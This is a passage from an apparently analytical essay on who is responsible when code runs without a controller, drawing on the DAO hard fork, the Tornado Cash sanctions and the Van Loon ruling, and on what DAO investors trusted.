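The DAO crisis made people step outside the rules, but it is hard to identify a single authority who decided that they should. The Ethereum Foundation framed the question and a few holders of ether voted on it, but miners and exchanges were free to ignore both. Each of them had reason to do what they expected the others to do, because a currency is worth little on a ledger that nobody else uses. In this respect the fork was more like a change of custom than an order, because nobody issued it. People can also agree in advance on how to make exceptions. Tezos, another blockchain, includes a procedure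 for changing its own protocol, including the procedure itself.

### Code that nobody can unplug

The developers of Tornado Cash, a service for making ether payments harder to trace, went further than The DAO and gave up their power to change the service's code. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool with other people's money and receives a secret key. Later she uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a different account, and observers can't tell whose deposit it was. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter or delete the pools.

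North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Six users sued. The law allowed the government to block "property" in which a foreign national had an interest, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable pools were not property. Judge Don Willett wrote that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody could own code that nobody could change, remove or keep others from using.

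In Willett's view, the pools were not contracts either, because a contract needs two parties. A lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner, who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. The sanctions hadn't stopped the hackers from getting their money out, because the pools kept working.

The decision concerns the wording of a 1977 statute, and BCLP, a law firm, notes that the decision probably doesn't cover the many DAOs that keep some control over their services. But Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points to legislation that requires DAOs to use code they can amend, and warns that the power to amend it could expose them to sanctions. The decision may therefore give developers a legal incentive to write code that nobody can amend, even to correct mistakes.

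The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but courts still held two of the developers responsible for their work. A Dutch court had convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. People can evidently be held responsible for a system of this kind, as institutions are for TCAS, even when nobody decides on individual transfers.

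For many users, the lack of a controller was an advantage because no operator could steal their deposits. One plaintiff had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out. The victims of North Korean theft most needed someone in charge, and they had never chosen to rely on the code.

### Whom the investors had trusted

People put about $160 million into The DAO, a fund whose terms said that only the code counted. This is weaker evidence against the dependence claim than it first seems. A similar fund with a legally responsible manager might have raised more, and some investors may only have wanted a quick profit. It is also unclear whether investors thought they were trusting only the code.

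If investors did trust The DAO's code, they had little basis for doing so. Few could have checked it themselves, and it had no track record. Szilágyi (2016) admitted in *DAO Wars*, a post on the Foundation's blog, that smart contracts had proved much harder to write than expected. Investors had better grounds for trusting Ethereum to run the code as written, and it did so throughout the attack. The lack of a track record was enough to make the investment rash, whether or not anyone was answerable, so the case doesn't establish the entitlement claim.

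Investors more likely trusted the people who had written and endorsed the code. Before the sale, the project appointed 12 "curators", including Buterin, and DuPont writes that these well-known people backed it. Famous supporters would have added nothing if the code had been enough for investors. This somewhat supports the belief claim, but investors may have taken the names only as a sign of quality, without expecting a curator to compensate them if something went wrong.

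The fork doesn't show that investors had been counting on the community to rescue them. Ethereum had advertised the opposite, and people who have lost money will usually accept a refund whatever they believed when they invested. The community wasn't answerable to them either, because nobody could make it return the money. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reported on an online poll, held three years after the fork, in which 63 per cent of almost 14,600 respondents said that such an intervention was never acceptable. The respondents had no money at stake in their answers, but investors in another fund like The DAO would be unwise to expect a refund.

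Some commentators thought the investors might be responsible. Reyes describes the argument that The DAO, which had never registered as a company, was legally a general partnership. Each participant, including those who had invested because they thought nobody was in charge, could then have been liable for the whole loss.
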